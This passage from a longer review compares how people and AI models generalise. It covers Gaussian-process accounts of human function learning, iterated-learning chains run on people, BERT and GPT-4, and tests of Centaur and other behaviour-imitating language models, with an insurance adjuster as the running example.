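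Both learners are Gaussian processes, the method that returned to its default value far from the six points in the previous section. Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues had already used them to combine the two accounts in *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes*. In *A rational model of function learning*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) then built a model that mixes four kinds of function, with prior weights of 8 for rising lines, 1 for falling lines, 0.1 for quadratic curves and 0.01 for other smooth curves, which gives rising lines 88% of the prior probability. They chose the weights to reflect how hard people find each kind of function to learn. The model's errors correlated with people's at 0.89 on 13 learning tasks that McDaniel and Busemeyer (2005) collected in *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation*.

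They also compared several models with the average extrapolations of DeLosh's students. The figures are correlations between the models' answers and the students':

| Model | Line | Exponential | Upside-down U |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.961 |
| Lines only | 0.996 | 0.972 | 0.277 |
| Similarity only | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.921 |
| All four kinds of function | 0.996 | 0.971 | 0.513 |
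| All four, with several relationships allowed | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.957 |

EXAM still fits slightly better than the last model, but it had two settings fitted separately for each function, while the Gaussian processes kept the same settings throughout. Correlation is also a poor measure of the systematic errors that made the experiment interesting, because a model whose answers are all 30 points too high can still score 1. The models' scores differ clearly only for the upside-down U.

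Lucas and colleagues added the last model to explain some 2004 experiments by Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke. In one of them, people saw points on parts of two parallel lines, with a gap between the parts. When asked about inputs in the gap, many gave some answers that matched one line and some that matched the other. The new model can reproduce this because it lets different points belong to different relationships, while a model with a single best answer for each input can't. However, Lucas and colleagues had individual data for only 12 participants.

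### Estimating a kernel from people's answers

Lucas and colleagues chose their kernels in advance. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, estimated them from people's extrapolations instead. They showed a group of people the same curve, asked each person to continue it, and treated each continuation as a random draw from what a single shared prior allows, given the data. They then looked for the kernel k that makes all the continuations together as probable as possible:

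maximise Π over people: p(this person's continuation | data, k)

They first tried this on artificial predictions whose kernel they knew. From one continuation they recovered only the short-range part of the kernel, but using several together they recovered the long-range part as well. They also recovered the kernel behind the predictions even though a different kernel had generated the data. This last check matters because Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) found in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* that a related method, which scores one prediction at a time, can favour a rough kernel even when the predictor's own kernel is smooth.

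In one experiment, 20 people recruited online continued six curves in a row, the last identical to the first. By the sixth, they were more confident and judged the size of the curve's swings more accurately. They still seemed to overestimate how strongly distant points on the curve are related.

Another 40 people continued a sawtooth and a staircase, patterns that standard kernels handle badly. A Gaussian process fitted to the sawtooth soon fell back to its default value, while one group of participants continued the teeth. A kernel estimated from that group's answers also continued them. But the researchers had first sorted the answers into three groups. For the staircase, they selected answers that took between 50 and 200 seconds and didn't vary too much, because these looked reasonable. The kernel that continues the staircase therefore describes only the participants who gave those answers.

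Wilson and colleagues also tested how far people prefer simple curves. They asked participants to rank seven curves that fitted the same five points, and collected 200 rankings across four such sets. The curve that scored best on a standard statistical criterion came first in 37% of the rankings. The curve that had generated the points and two smoother ones each came first in 15–18%, and the three wigglier curves together came first in less than a fifth. So people largely agreed in rejecting the wigglier curves but disagreed about which of the others was best.

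The method treats this disagreement between people as if it were one person's uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues accept that people's biases differ, but they pool the answers because they are mainly interested in what people share. A pooled kernel could guide an imitator of people in general. To imitate one insurance adjuster, a developer would need the adjuster's own kernel, and estimating it would take many of her extrapolations.

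### Patterns made of parts

Suppose a shop's ice-cream sales peak every summer and also grow from year to year. Most people would expect both the growth and the summer peaks to continue. Kernels can express such combinations, because adding or multiplying two kernels gives another valid kernel. With a linear and a periodic kernel,

linear + periodic gives a steady trend with a regular wave on top

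linear × periodic gives a wave that gets larger as x moves away from zero

*Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people understand complicated functions by breaking them into simple parts like these. Participants preferred continuations built from such parts to others, and a model with this structure best described functions sampled from people's prior. *Compositional inductive biases in function learning* (Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2017) reports that people find functions with this structure more predictable than similar functions without it, and remember them better.

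This helps explain how people can extrapolate so far from so few examples. Someone who recognises a trend and a yearly cycle in sales figures can predict sales several summers ahead, while a learner that relies only on nearby points has none to use that far ahead. An imitator that lacked the idea of a cycle, or combined cycles and trends differently, could fit the same figures and still predict different sales from the person it imitates.

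### Priors that change

A person's prior over functions can shift within minutes. In *Learning to Learn Functions*, Li, Callaway and colleagues (2023) ran three online experiments in which people saw ten training graphs, predicted a hidden point on each and then saw the answer. In each experiment, two groups trained on different kinds of function, then saw the same test graphs.

| Participants | How the training graphs differed | Difference on the identical test graphs |
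|---|---|---|
| 81 | Average height of about 95 or 45 | Answers about 7 points higher after the high graphs |
| 105 | Rising or falling trend | Answers about 22 points apart on one side of the data and 17 on the other, in the direction of the trend |
| 100 | Smooth or wiggly | Answers about 14 points apart, because the smooth group followed the data further |

All three effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The first was modest, since the training graphs differed by 50 points and the answers by only 7. In the second experiment, each test graph contained a single dot, which fits a rising line and a falling line equally well, so the difference between the groups must come from their priors. In the third experiment, the answers to some test graphs fell into two clusters, one continuing the visible trend and the other returning to the average height. Some participants seemed to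 switch between these strategies from one graph to the next.

People's beliefs about the subject also affect how they extrapolate. *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a doctoral thesis, reports that people tended to fall back on their prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well. DeLosh and colleagues saw no such effect when they repeated the upside-down U experiment with 24 new students and a story about plant hormones and plant height, as the extrapolations were nearly identical to the earlier ones. But this is a weak test, because most students probably had no strong expectations about either story.

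Even the preference for rising lines may come from experience. Jagadish and colleagues used a language model to generate about 10,000 everyday prediction problems, such as predicting someone's weight from the calories they eat. About 75% of the relationships were linear, and the lines mostly rose and passed close to zero. This is consistent with people expecting the relationships they usually encounter, but it doesn't show where the preference comes from.

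The way a demonstrator extrapolates is therefore not a fixed target for an imitator. The adjuster's response to her first flood claim may depend on which other claims she handled that week and on whether she thinks of a flood as a kind of burst pipe or a kind of storm.

### From curves to decisions

All these experiments use a single input, chosen by the experimenter. Participants see one bar on the screen, so they never have to decide which of two inputs matters, as they would when choosing between the suddenness rule and the date rule. Two people could therefore continue every curve in the same way and still disagree about the man whose pipe burst while he was abroad.

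The participants were mostly students and online workers, and the tasks took minutes. DeLosh's students saw one example at a time and had to remember the others, while Wilson's and Li's participants saw the points plotted together. Wilson and colleagues think people may show different biases in the two formats. Plots make it easier to separate what people expect from what they have forgotten, but an adjuster's past cases are more like the examples DeLosh's students saw.

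## How can a learner's prior be measured by iterated learning?

Wilson and colleagues inferred the prior that best explained people's extrapolations. Iterated learning, where each learner studies only the previous learner's answers, can measure the prior more directly. If learners choose each hypothesis with its posterior probability, the frequency of each hypothesis later in the chain matches its prior probability, so an experimenter can estimate the prior by counting how often each hypothesis appears.

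### A chain of trainees

Suppose every trainee at the insurer initially assigns a probability of 0.8 to the date rule and 0.2 to the suddenness rule. Each trainee sees one decision the previous trainee made about a late report of sudden damage. Trainees apply their rules loosely, so those who follow the date rule refuse such a claim 90% of the time, and those who follow the suddenness rule refuse it 40% of the time.

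By Bayes' rule, a trainee who sees a refusal gives the date rule a probability of

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.9

and a trainee who sees a payment gives it 0.08/(0.08 + 0.12) = 0.4. The trainee then picks one of the two rules at random with these probabilities and decides a claim for the next trainee to see. The chance that the next trainee follows the date rule is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85 if the previous one did

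0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60 if the previous one did not

In the long run, the share π of trainees who follow the date rule must satisfy π = 0.85π + 0.60(1 − π), which gives π = 0.8, the same as the prior. The first trainee's rule soon makes little difference, because each step cuts the gap between the probability of the date rule and 0.8 by three quarters. If the first trainee follows the suddenness rule, the next three have a 60%, 75% and 79% chance of following the date rule.

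Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that this holds in general. Suppose one learner's hypothesis is a random draw from the prior P(h). The data d that this learner produces then have the probability P(d) = Σ P(d | h) · P(h), which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. The next learner therefore adopts a given h with probability

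Σ over d: P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ over d: P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h)

so a chain that has reached the prior stays there. It gets there from any starting point as long as it can pass from every hypothesis to every other and doesn't alternate in a fixed rhythm. If the two rules never led to the same decision and no trainee ever slipped, the whole chain would keep the first trainee's rule.

Griffiths and Kalish also recognised the procedure as a *Gibbs sampler*, a standard algorithm that draws from a complicated distribution by redrawing one variable at a time. Here the variables are the hypothesis and the data. Each learner draws a hypothesis given the data, then new data given the hypothesis.

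The amount of data each learner sees affects how fast the chain converges but not where it ends up. If each trainee saw ten decisions instead of one, the distance from the prior would shrink by only about 11% per step, so it would take 20 trainees to cut it to a tenth. Short chains work best when little information passes between learners. The proof also assumes that all the learners have the same prior and know how the data was generated.

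### Chains of people

In 2007, psychologists tested the prediction on 288 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, in 32 chains of nine. Each student learned to match the height of a vertical bar to the width of a horizontal bar. They did 50 rounds with feedback and then 50 without, and half of the second 50 used new widths. Each student's answers in the second 50 rounds became the next student's training examples, without the students knowing.

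The first student in each chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs of numbers, with eight chains for each. Of the 32 chains, 28 ended on a rising line, usually after a few generations. Three ended on a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth student. All eight chains that began with the falling line kept it for at least one generation, and two kept it to the end.

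The 87.5% share of rising lines is close to the 88% that Lucas and colleagues later assumed in their model. But eight chains started on a rising line, and the researchers say they would need much more data to confirm that the chains had converged. The students also saw examples from the whole scale, so the experiment measured which shapes people expect, not how they extend a curve beyond their examples.

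Griffiths, Christian and Kalish applied the method to categories in *Using category structures to test iterated learning*. They used a participant's responses on one trial to generate what the same person or another would see on the next. Using the same person throughout could help with imitating an individual, since it would measure her prior rather than a population's. For example, an insurer might show its adjuster three claims of some unnamed kind, ask which others belong with them, show her three of the claims she chose, and repeat. However, she might remember her earlier answers, which would violate the proof's requirement that each step depend only on the latest data.

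### Learners who pick the best rule

The trainees above chose a rule at random, in proportion to its probability. If they always adopted the more probable rule, a refusal would lead every trainee to the date rule (0.72 against 0.08), and a payment would lead them all to the suddenness rule (0.12 against 0.08). The table shows how many trainees follow the date rule in the long run under each policy.

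| Prior for the date rule | Trainees who sample | Trainees who pick the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% |

For trainees who pick the best rule, any prior between about 0.31 and 0.86 gives 80%, because the prior matters only when it changes which rule they pick. An experimenter who saw 80% and assumed the trainees were sampling could be badly wrong about their prior.

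Such chains can also exaggerate a slight preference. In an example from Griffiths and Kalish, learners choose between two languages after hearing how a speaker responds to one object. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. If learners always pick the more probable language, any prior between 0.5 and 0.95 for one language leads to about 95% of them speaking it. This happens because half of the examples fit both languages equally well, and a learner who hears one of these picks the language the prior favours. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, argue that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases in this way.

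The 28 chains that ended on rising lines could therefore reflect a strong preference or a weak one. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people in many learning experiments choose options roughly in proportion to their probability, which supports the sampling assumption. The bar experiment did not test whether the students did this.

### BERT's sentences

*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) used a chain to find out which sentences are probable under BERT. BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, so it has no direct way to write a sentence from scratch. The researchers hid one word of a sentence at random, had BERT sample a replacement, and repeated this many thousands of times. The random order was important because BERT's predictions for different positions may not fit together into one consistent distribution.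 If they don't, the result of visiting the positions in a fixed order can depend on the order chosen.

The resulting sentences resembled BERT's training text in many ways. Their ranking of words by frequency correlated at 0.75 with the ranking in that text, though nouns were somewhat too common and verbs too rare. When 1,016 people rated how natural sentences sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, BERT's short sentences scored 10 points lower than short ones from Wikipedia, and its longer sentences did worse. One of them read "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters." Differences in grammar and length did not fully explain the gap, so people were noticing something the comparison with the training text had not captured.

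### Chains of prompts

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran chains on GPT-4. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked the question again with that age. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. They set GPT-4 to sample its words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one.

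They chose tasks for which earlier researchers had run such chains with people, and compared the results mostly by eye, because the human results were available only as published graphs. For six everyday quantities, such as lifespans, cake baking times and film takings, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's. The clearest difference was in the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's answers were more accurate, which made it a worse imitator of the participants.

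Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether the measured prior could predict answers outside the chain. They asked GPT-4 how strongly various proteins affect a gene, and modelled its answers using Bayes' rule with different priors. For proteins that switch the gene on, predictions from the measured prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior. For proteins that switch it off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller typical error. These results support the measured prior only weakly.

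GPT-4's weights stayed fixed throughout, so these chains measure the prior the trained model applies to a prompt. Much of that prior presumably comes from its training text. It is different from the inductive bias that determines which function training produces.

### Does the model sample at all?

In another of Zhu and Griffiths' tasks, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. A program then simulated ten flips with that chance of heads, and GPT-4 saw the results in the next round. The predictions drifted towards 0 and 100, as they do in human chains, which would suggest a prior that a given coin nearly always lands on the same side.

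Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a model just repeats the proportion it has seen, so that seven heads out of ten become 70 out of 100. The next ten flips might then give eight heads, and the ten after that six. The count keeps changing at random until it reaches ten or zero, where it stays. Since the expected count is the same at every step, a chain that starts with three heads has a 30% chance of ending at ten and a 70% chance of ending at zero. The final counts from many such chains look like a prior for extremely biased coins, even though the model didn't use a prior.

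The final distribution in such a chain depends on the starting count, unlike in a chain of learners who sample. Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting count for six models from 2024. OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like the proportion-repeater. Meta's Llama 3.1 and two Claude models from Anthropic each gave the same distribution whatever the starting count, but none of these distributions was U-shaped. The Claude models' answers clustered around 50 heads, and Llama's leaned towards low numbers. Chains of the larger gpt-4o always ended near 100 heads because the model avoided predicting zero heads, so they could get stuck only at the high end.

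Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its U-shaped result could still reflect a real prior. Zhu and Griffiths' check for convergence doesn't help much, because it put convergence on the coin task at the first step, even though the answers kept spreading out afterwards. They used a Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects whether answers have moved up or down, so it can miss a distribution that spreads equally in both directions.

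On the lifespan task, every model that Cui and Yu tested reached similar distributions from different starting ages. They concluded that the models were sampling, but a chain of trainees who always pick the best rule also ends in the same place wherever it starts, and with a prior of 0.5 it still ends at 80%. Similar results from different starting points therefore don't show that a model is sampling, although different results would show that it isn't sampling from a posterior in the way the proof requires. Giving the model the same prompt many times would be a more direct test. If it samples from a posterior, its answers should be spread as widely as the posterior, and if it picks the best answer, they should be nearly identical.

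### Invented languages

*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of Llama 3 models and 15 mixed pairs on the same language task. Participants learned made-up words such as "watopo" for pictures that differed in shape, colour and number. They then played a game in which one partner named a picture and the other had to find it among several. The words changed as the pairs played.

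At the end, each player named 27 pictures. On average, 84% of the labels were unique in the human pairs and 62% in the model pairs, so the models more often used one word for several pictures. The models' words were also longer, and the parts of each word came in a more fixed order. The mixed pairs' languages were closer to those of the human pairs.

These differences don't directly measure the learners' priors. The players were trying to communicate, and the models always chose the most likely next token. The models also had the vocabulary in their prompts, while people had to remember it. Before the game, people identified the right word 47% of the time and the models 97%, so some of the later differences may come from memory.

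To measure the bias of training itself, researchers would need a chain in which each network trains on the previous one's output. Something similar happens when developers train models on text from earlier models, which can lead to "model collapse", where models lose track of rare events. Kouwenhoven and colleagues interpret this as text drifting towards what suits models instead of people. How accurately such a chain would reveal the networks' prior depends on how gradient descent chooses between functions that fit the data. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can be seen as a search for the most probable hypothesis, in which case the chain could exaggerate weak preferences. If it instead samples roughly evenly from the weight settings that fit the data, as Valle Pérez and colleagues assume, the chain should settle on the prior.

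## Do models extrapolate as people do?

The simplest way to compare people and models is to give both the same new examples and then ask about cases the examples leave open. Few researchers have done exactly this. Others have compared a model's answers with findings from earlier experiments on people, or trained a model on human choices and tested it on new tasks.

### Number pairs in a prompt

Akata and colleagues drew curves from Gaussian processes with known kernels. They gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 points from each curve as plain text, and asked them to predict the output for a new input. With enough points, the models' errors were often close to those of a Gaussian process with the right kernel, and well below those of a rule that copies the output of the nearest point.

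The researchers measured which functions a model favours by scoring each kernel on the average log-probability it assigns to the model's answers. For curves with a single input, a kernel for very jagged functions scored highest and one for very smooth functions scored lowest. People seem to prefer smooth, predictable functions, so this looks like a clear difference between models and people.

Much of it may come from the scoring, however. Suppose that after the same examples both kernels predict 10, the smooth one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the jagged one with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers 10.5. That answer is more than 20,000 times as probable under the jagged kernel, because its prediction has a wider spread. A smooth learner that is slightly noisy would therefore look jagged. Akata and colleagues tried a correction that adds the same extra variance to every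 kernel's prediction. In this example, an extra variance of 0.25 makes the answer 1.5 times as probable under the smooth kernel as under the jagged one. With the correction, smoother kernels fitted the models' answers better in some cases.

One remaining difference is that the models' answers fitted short length-scales best, which means that each example influenced only nearby answers. The people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment seemed to make the opposite error, overestimating how strongly distant points are related. But Akata and colleagues tested no people. Their new inputs also came from the same range as the examples, so the study shows more about how models fill gaps than about how they continue a curve beyond its end.

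### A prior from generated tasks

Jagadish and colleagues did test continuation. The everyday prediction problems that their language model generated were mostly linear, but about 12% were exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. The language model estimated the true values, not what people would answer. The researchers then trained a separate neural network on these problems to predict the next output from some of a problem's input–output pairs. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so it could adapt to a new problem only through the examples it was given. They call this network ERMI, for "ecologically rational meta-learned inference". It behaves approximately like a Bayesian learner whose prior is the mix of generated problems.

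ERMI had larger errors on the kinds of functions that people find hard to learn. Its error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones, and it did worse on functions that change direction or repeat. When it learned a line from examples in the middle of the scale, as in Kwantes and Neal's experiment, its answers outside that range were too low, like the human participants' answers. The shortfall was larger at the low end.

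In another experiment, people looked at 24 scatter plots and drew the curve they thought lay behind each one. In one version the points filled only 40% of the plot, so people had to extend the curve. The researchers compared ERMI with a similar network trained on the prior that Lucas and colleagues had written by hand. The figures are mean squared differences from people's answers:

| | ERMI | Network with the hand-written prior |
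|---|---|---|
| Points fill the plot | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Points fill only the centre | 0.022 | 0.042 |

ERMI was not trained on human answers, so its human-like errors must come largely from the mix of problems in its training. That mix came from a language model trained mostly on text that people wrote. Such text therefore seems to contain enough information about which relationships are common to reproduce several human biases. This is encouraging for imitation, because an imitator trained on text could acquire part of the human prior without anyone measuring it.

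This doesn't show that language models use this prior when they extrapolate. ERMI is a different network trained only on function problems, and the language model that generated those problems might continue a curve quite differently. The test inputs were also new to ERMI only in that they lay outside the range of the examples it had just been given. Its training problems had included thousands of straight lines.

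### Learning a ranking

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, gave people and language models the same novel facts. The facts came from invented rankings of five famous Americans by skill at chess, such as Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley, Roosevelt. Learners saw only sentences about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein" and "Lincoln is worse at chess than Einstein", and marked each as true or false. Each pair of names always appeared in the same order. The test then reversed the order ("Einstein is worse at chess than Lincoln") and asked about people who were not neighbours.

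The researchers recruited 72 people online, and 54 of them learned the sentences well enough to be included. They also fine-tuned three open models with 67 to 70 billion parameters, using five seeds for each of twelve rankings.

| | Learned sentences, end of training | Whole test, Einstein ranked above Presley | Whole test, Presley ranked above Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 90% | 86% |
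| Fine-tuned models | 100% | 79% | 73% |

The 40-question test included the eight training sentences, so a learner who had memorised those and guessed the rest would score 60%. The fine-tuned models scored higher, but they were at chance on reversed sentences. A model could fit the training sentences equally well by memorising eight answers or by learning a ranking of the five people, and fine-tuning did not reliably produce the ranking.

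The same models did better when Han and McClelland put the sentences and their answers in the prompt, without changing the models' weights. They still did not do as well as people, and they did worse when Presley ranked above Einstein.

This suggests that the same network has different inductive biases when it learns from fine-tuning than when it learns from its prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the right answer becomes more probable after particular strings of words. The loss doesn't reward the network for getting the reversed string right, and in these runs gradient descent found weights that got it wrong. When the facts are in the prompt, the network uses abilities it acquired in pretraining from ordinary text, which often states a fact and then relies on it in other words. An insurer could therefore get different answers about a first flood claim depending on whether it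 trained a model on the adjuster's decisions or pasted them into the prompt.

The two biases are related, because training can change how a model learns from a prompt. After Akata and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on smooth curves, its answers to new examples in the prompt became much more probable under the smooth kernel.

Han and McClelland excluded the 18 people who learned least well, which inflates the human scores. They fine-tuned the models on ten sentences (the eight plus two fillers) for 75 passes, after only a limited search for good settings, and training on varied wordings might have worked better. People who said they had kept the whole ranking in mind scored about ten points higher than the rest. When the researchers gave one model the ranking as a single line in the prompt, it answered almost perfectly, so it could use a ranking but had not formed one from the separate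 sentences. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models trained to reason at length may be better at forming a ranking this way.

### A model trained on ten million choices

The most direct test of whether an imitator behaves as people do in new tasks is Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The researchers rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. A typical passage explains that there are two slot machines, then lists which one a participant picked each time and what it paid. Fine-tuning added 0.15% more weights and counted only errors in predicting people's choices, so Centaur is a behaviour-cloning model whose demonstrators are the participants.

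Each model's score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. For the 10% of participants left out of training, Centaur scored 0.44, which is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64%. The unmodified Llama scored 0.58 (56%). Specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks scored 0.56 (57%), and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

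Predicting the behaviour of new participants in a familiar experiment tests held-out performance. The researchers then tested predictions further from the training data. The guessing column gives the score of a model that treats all options as equally likely.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
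| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | 1.61, if there were five options |

The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets, but the training data contained the spaceship version of the same task. The training data also included tasks with two slot machines and with more than three, so the three-machine task fell between cases Centaur had already seen. Together, the results show that Centaur doesn't depend on the exact wording or number of options it was trained on, but neither task is far from its training data.

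The researchers deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the fine-tuning data, so the logic questions came from a new domain. They were based on a law school admission test whose questions normally have five options. Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama did, but if these questions also had five options, it did no better than guessing. A model that is too confident when it is wrong can score this badly even if it often favours the answer people chose. Even so, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes this result as capturing behaviour in an entirely new domain, which is generous. Centaur also did well on six other tasks outside its fine-tuning data, including moral decisions and economic games. Llama's original training text may have described some of these experiments and their usual results, so it is hard to say how new any published task was.

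*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports a similar test, with whole studies left out of training. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters came within 0.151 of the distribution of people's answers, on a measure where the best achievable distance was about 0.125. But matching the distribution can make individual predictions worse. If people's answers are normally distributed with a variance of 1, always predicting the average gives an expected squared error of 1, while drawing predictions from the correct distribution gives an error of 2. An insurer that wants decisions like those of its staff as a group needs a different model from an insurer that wants the most likely decision on each file.

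### Predicting a choice and making one

In the scores above, Centaur predicts each choice after reading everything the real participant did before it. An imitator in use can rely only on its own earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, show why this matters with a gambling task in which one machine pays out more often for 50 rounds and the other for the next 50. If a participant switches machines once, a rule that always predicts the previous choice will be right on 98 of the last 99 rounds, but it will never switch when it plays the game itself.

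Centaur predicted choices on this task better than Llama did, yet when it played alone it adapted only weakly after the change, and in some runs not at all. Llama adapted more when it played alone. The choices to be predicted came from a simple learning formula and not from people, so this result shows that a model can predict choices well without playing well, but it is weaker evidence of how human either model is.

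Another task, the horizon task, used real human data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and Centaur playing alone did not reproduce this. Earlier results from Binz and colleagues on the same kind of task had suggested the opposite. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and did a similar amount of deliberate exploration. The average reward could match even if the pattern across rounds did not, but the two accounts of exploration are hard to reconcile without directly comparing the simulations.

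Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in the fine-tuning data. Participants work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and also behaved more like people. Centaur made far more errors than people, often because it kept using the old rule. This task is a better guide to new situations than the carpets or the three machines, and Centaur did worse on it, though it is only one task.

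### Instructions and small changes of wording

Many participants repeat or alternate their choices in regular ways, so a model could predict those choices without using the task description. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it still beat them on two.

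Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. Their results more firmly support a weaker claim, that Centaur tended to continue the pattern of past choices when the instructions conflicted with it. Centaur does use the context, since it scored significantly better with the original text in every case. Past choices are also legitimate evidence about a person's next one. The order to answer "J" is more revealing, because people would presumably have obeyed it. Participants usually follow instructions, so "do what the instructions ask" and "continue the pattern of choices" fit most of the training data equally well.

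Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a few words in 30 descriptions of moral and immoral acts. On the larger set they drew from, an earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's. The table shows some ratings by people and by GPT-4o-mini, with negative numbers for immoral acts:

| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
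|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.5 | −3.8 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.4 | −3.5 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito | 1.2 | −3.3 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to get information | −2.3 | −3.9 |
| Taking a wounded fighter's hand to get information | −1.2 | −2.6 |

The model's ratings hardly changed for the shave or the mosquito, but on the last pair its rating moved slightly more than people's. Schröder and colleagues also report notable discrepancies for Centaur, and large differences between models on the new items. They argue that we should expect language models to generalise to similar wording rather than similar meanings. The last pair suggests this is too strong as a general rule, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model by current standards. But the high correlation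 on the original items did not indicate that the model would fail on some of the new ones.

### Does the process matter?

Some critics object less to Centaur's predictions than to the conclusions drawn from them. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Centaur has not been severely tested, that it lacks basic human limits and so behaves implausibly under simple manipulations, and that successful prediction does not amount to explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) cites a method called GeCCo, in which a language model writes short, readable programs that describe how people choose. Without fine-tuning, these programs predicted people's choices at least as well as Centaur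 did, so predicting people this well doesn't require Centaur's process.

Centaur's developers do not appear to have published a formal reply to their critics. They did not answer Live Science's questions before it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, its report on one of the critical studies. Their original paper anticipates part of the criticism. It presents a predictive model as a first step towards a theory, and it includes tests in which Centaur runs on its own choices. In one of these tests, Centaur predicted human players' moves 64% of the time and an artificial player's only 35%, and human observers had shown the same weakness. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this means Centaur has picked up something important about human cognition. A simpler possible explanation is that Centaur was trained on human behaviour, so it had much less opportunity to learn how artificial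 players behave.

An imitator can be useful without explaining anything, as Namazova and colleagues argue with the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. But how an imitator reaches its answers matters when the only evidence of matching behaviour comes from familiar situations. Agreement on old cases is a much stronger reason to expect agreement on new ones if the two systems reach their answers in the same way. An imitator that mostly continued the adjuster's recent run of payments and refusals might predict her well for years while learning very little about how she would judge a flood.

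## Do similar representations mean similar generalisation?

Researchers can investigate whether two systems reach their answers in the same way by giving them the same inputs and comparing their internal representations. These comparisons have led to a hopeful argument that underspecification should shrink as models grow. Capable models seem to be converging on one way of representing the world, and people may represent it that way too, since they deal with the same world. If so, larger models should increasingly agree with each other and with people, even about new situations.

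### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different architectures, tasks and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and a network that learns from either recovers more and more of the reality behind them.

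Here, a representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input at one of its layers. Huh and colleagues compared networks by which inputs had representations close together. Among 78 image models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than weak models did. The researchers then gave pictures from Wikipedia to image models and their captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the image models in which items it represented as similar, although it had learned only from text. Language models that more closely matched one particular image model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

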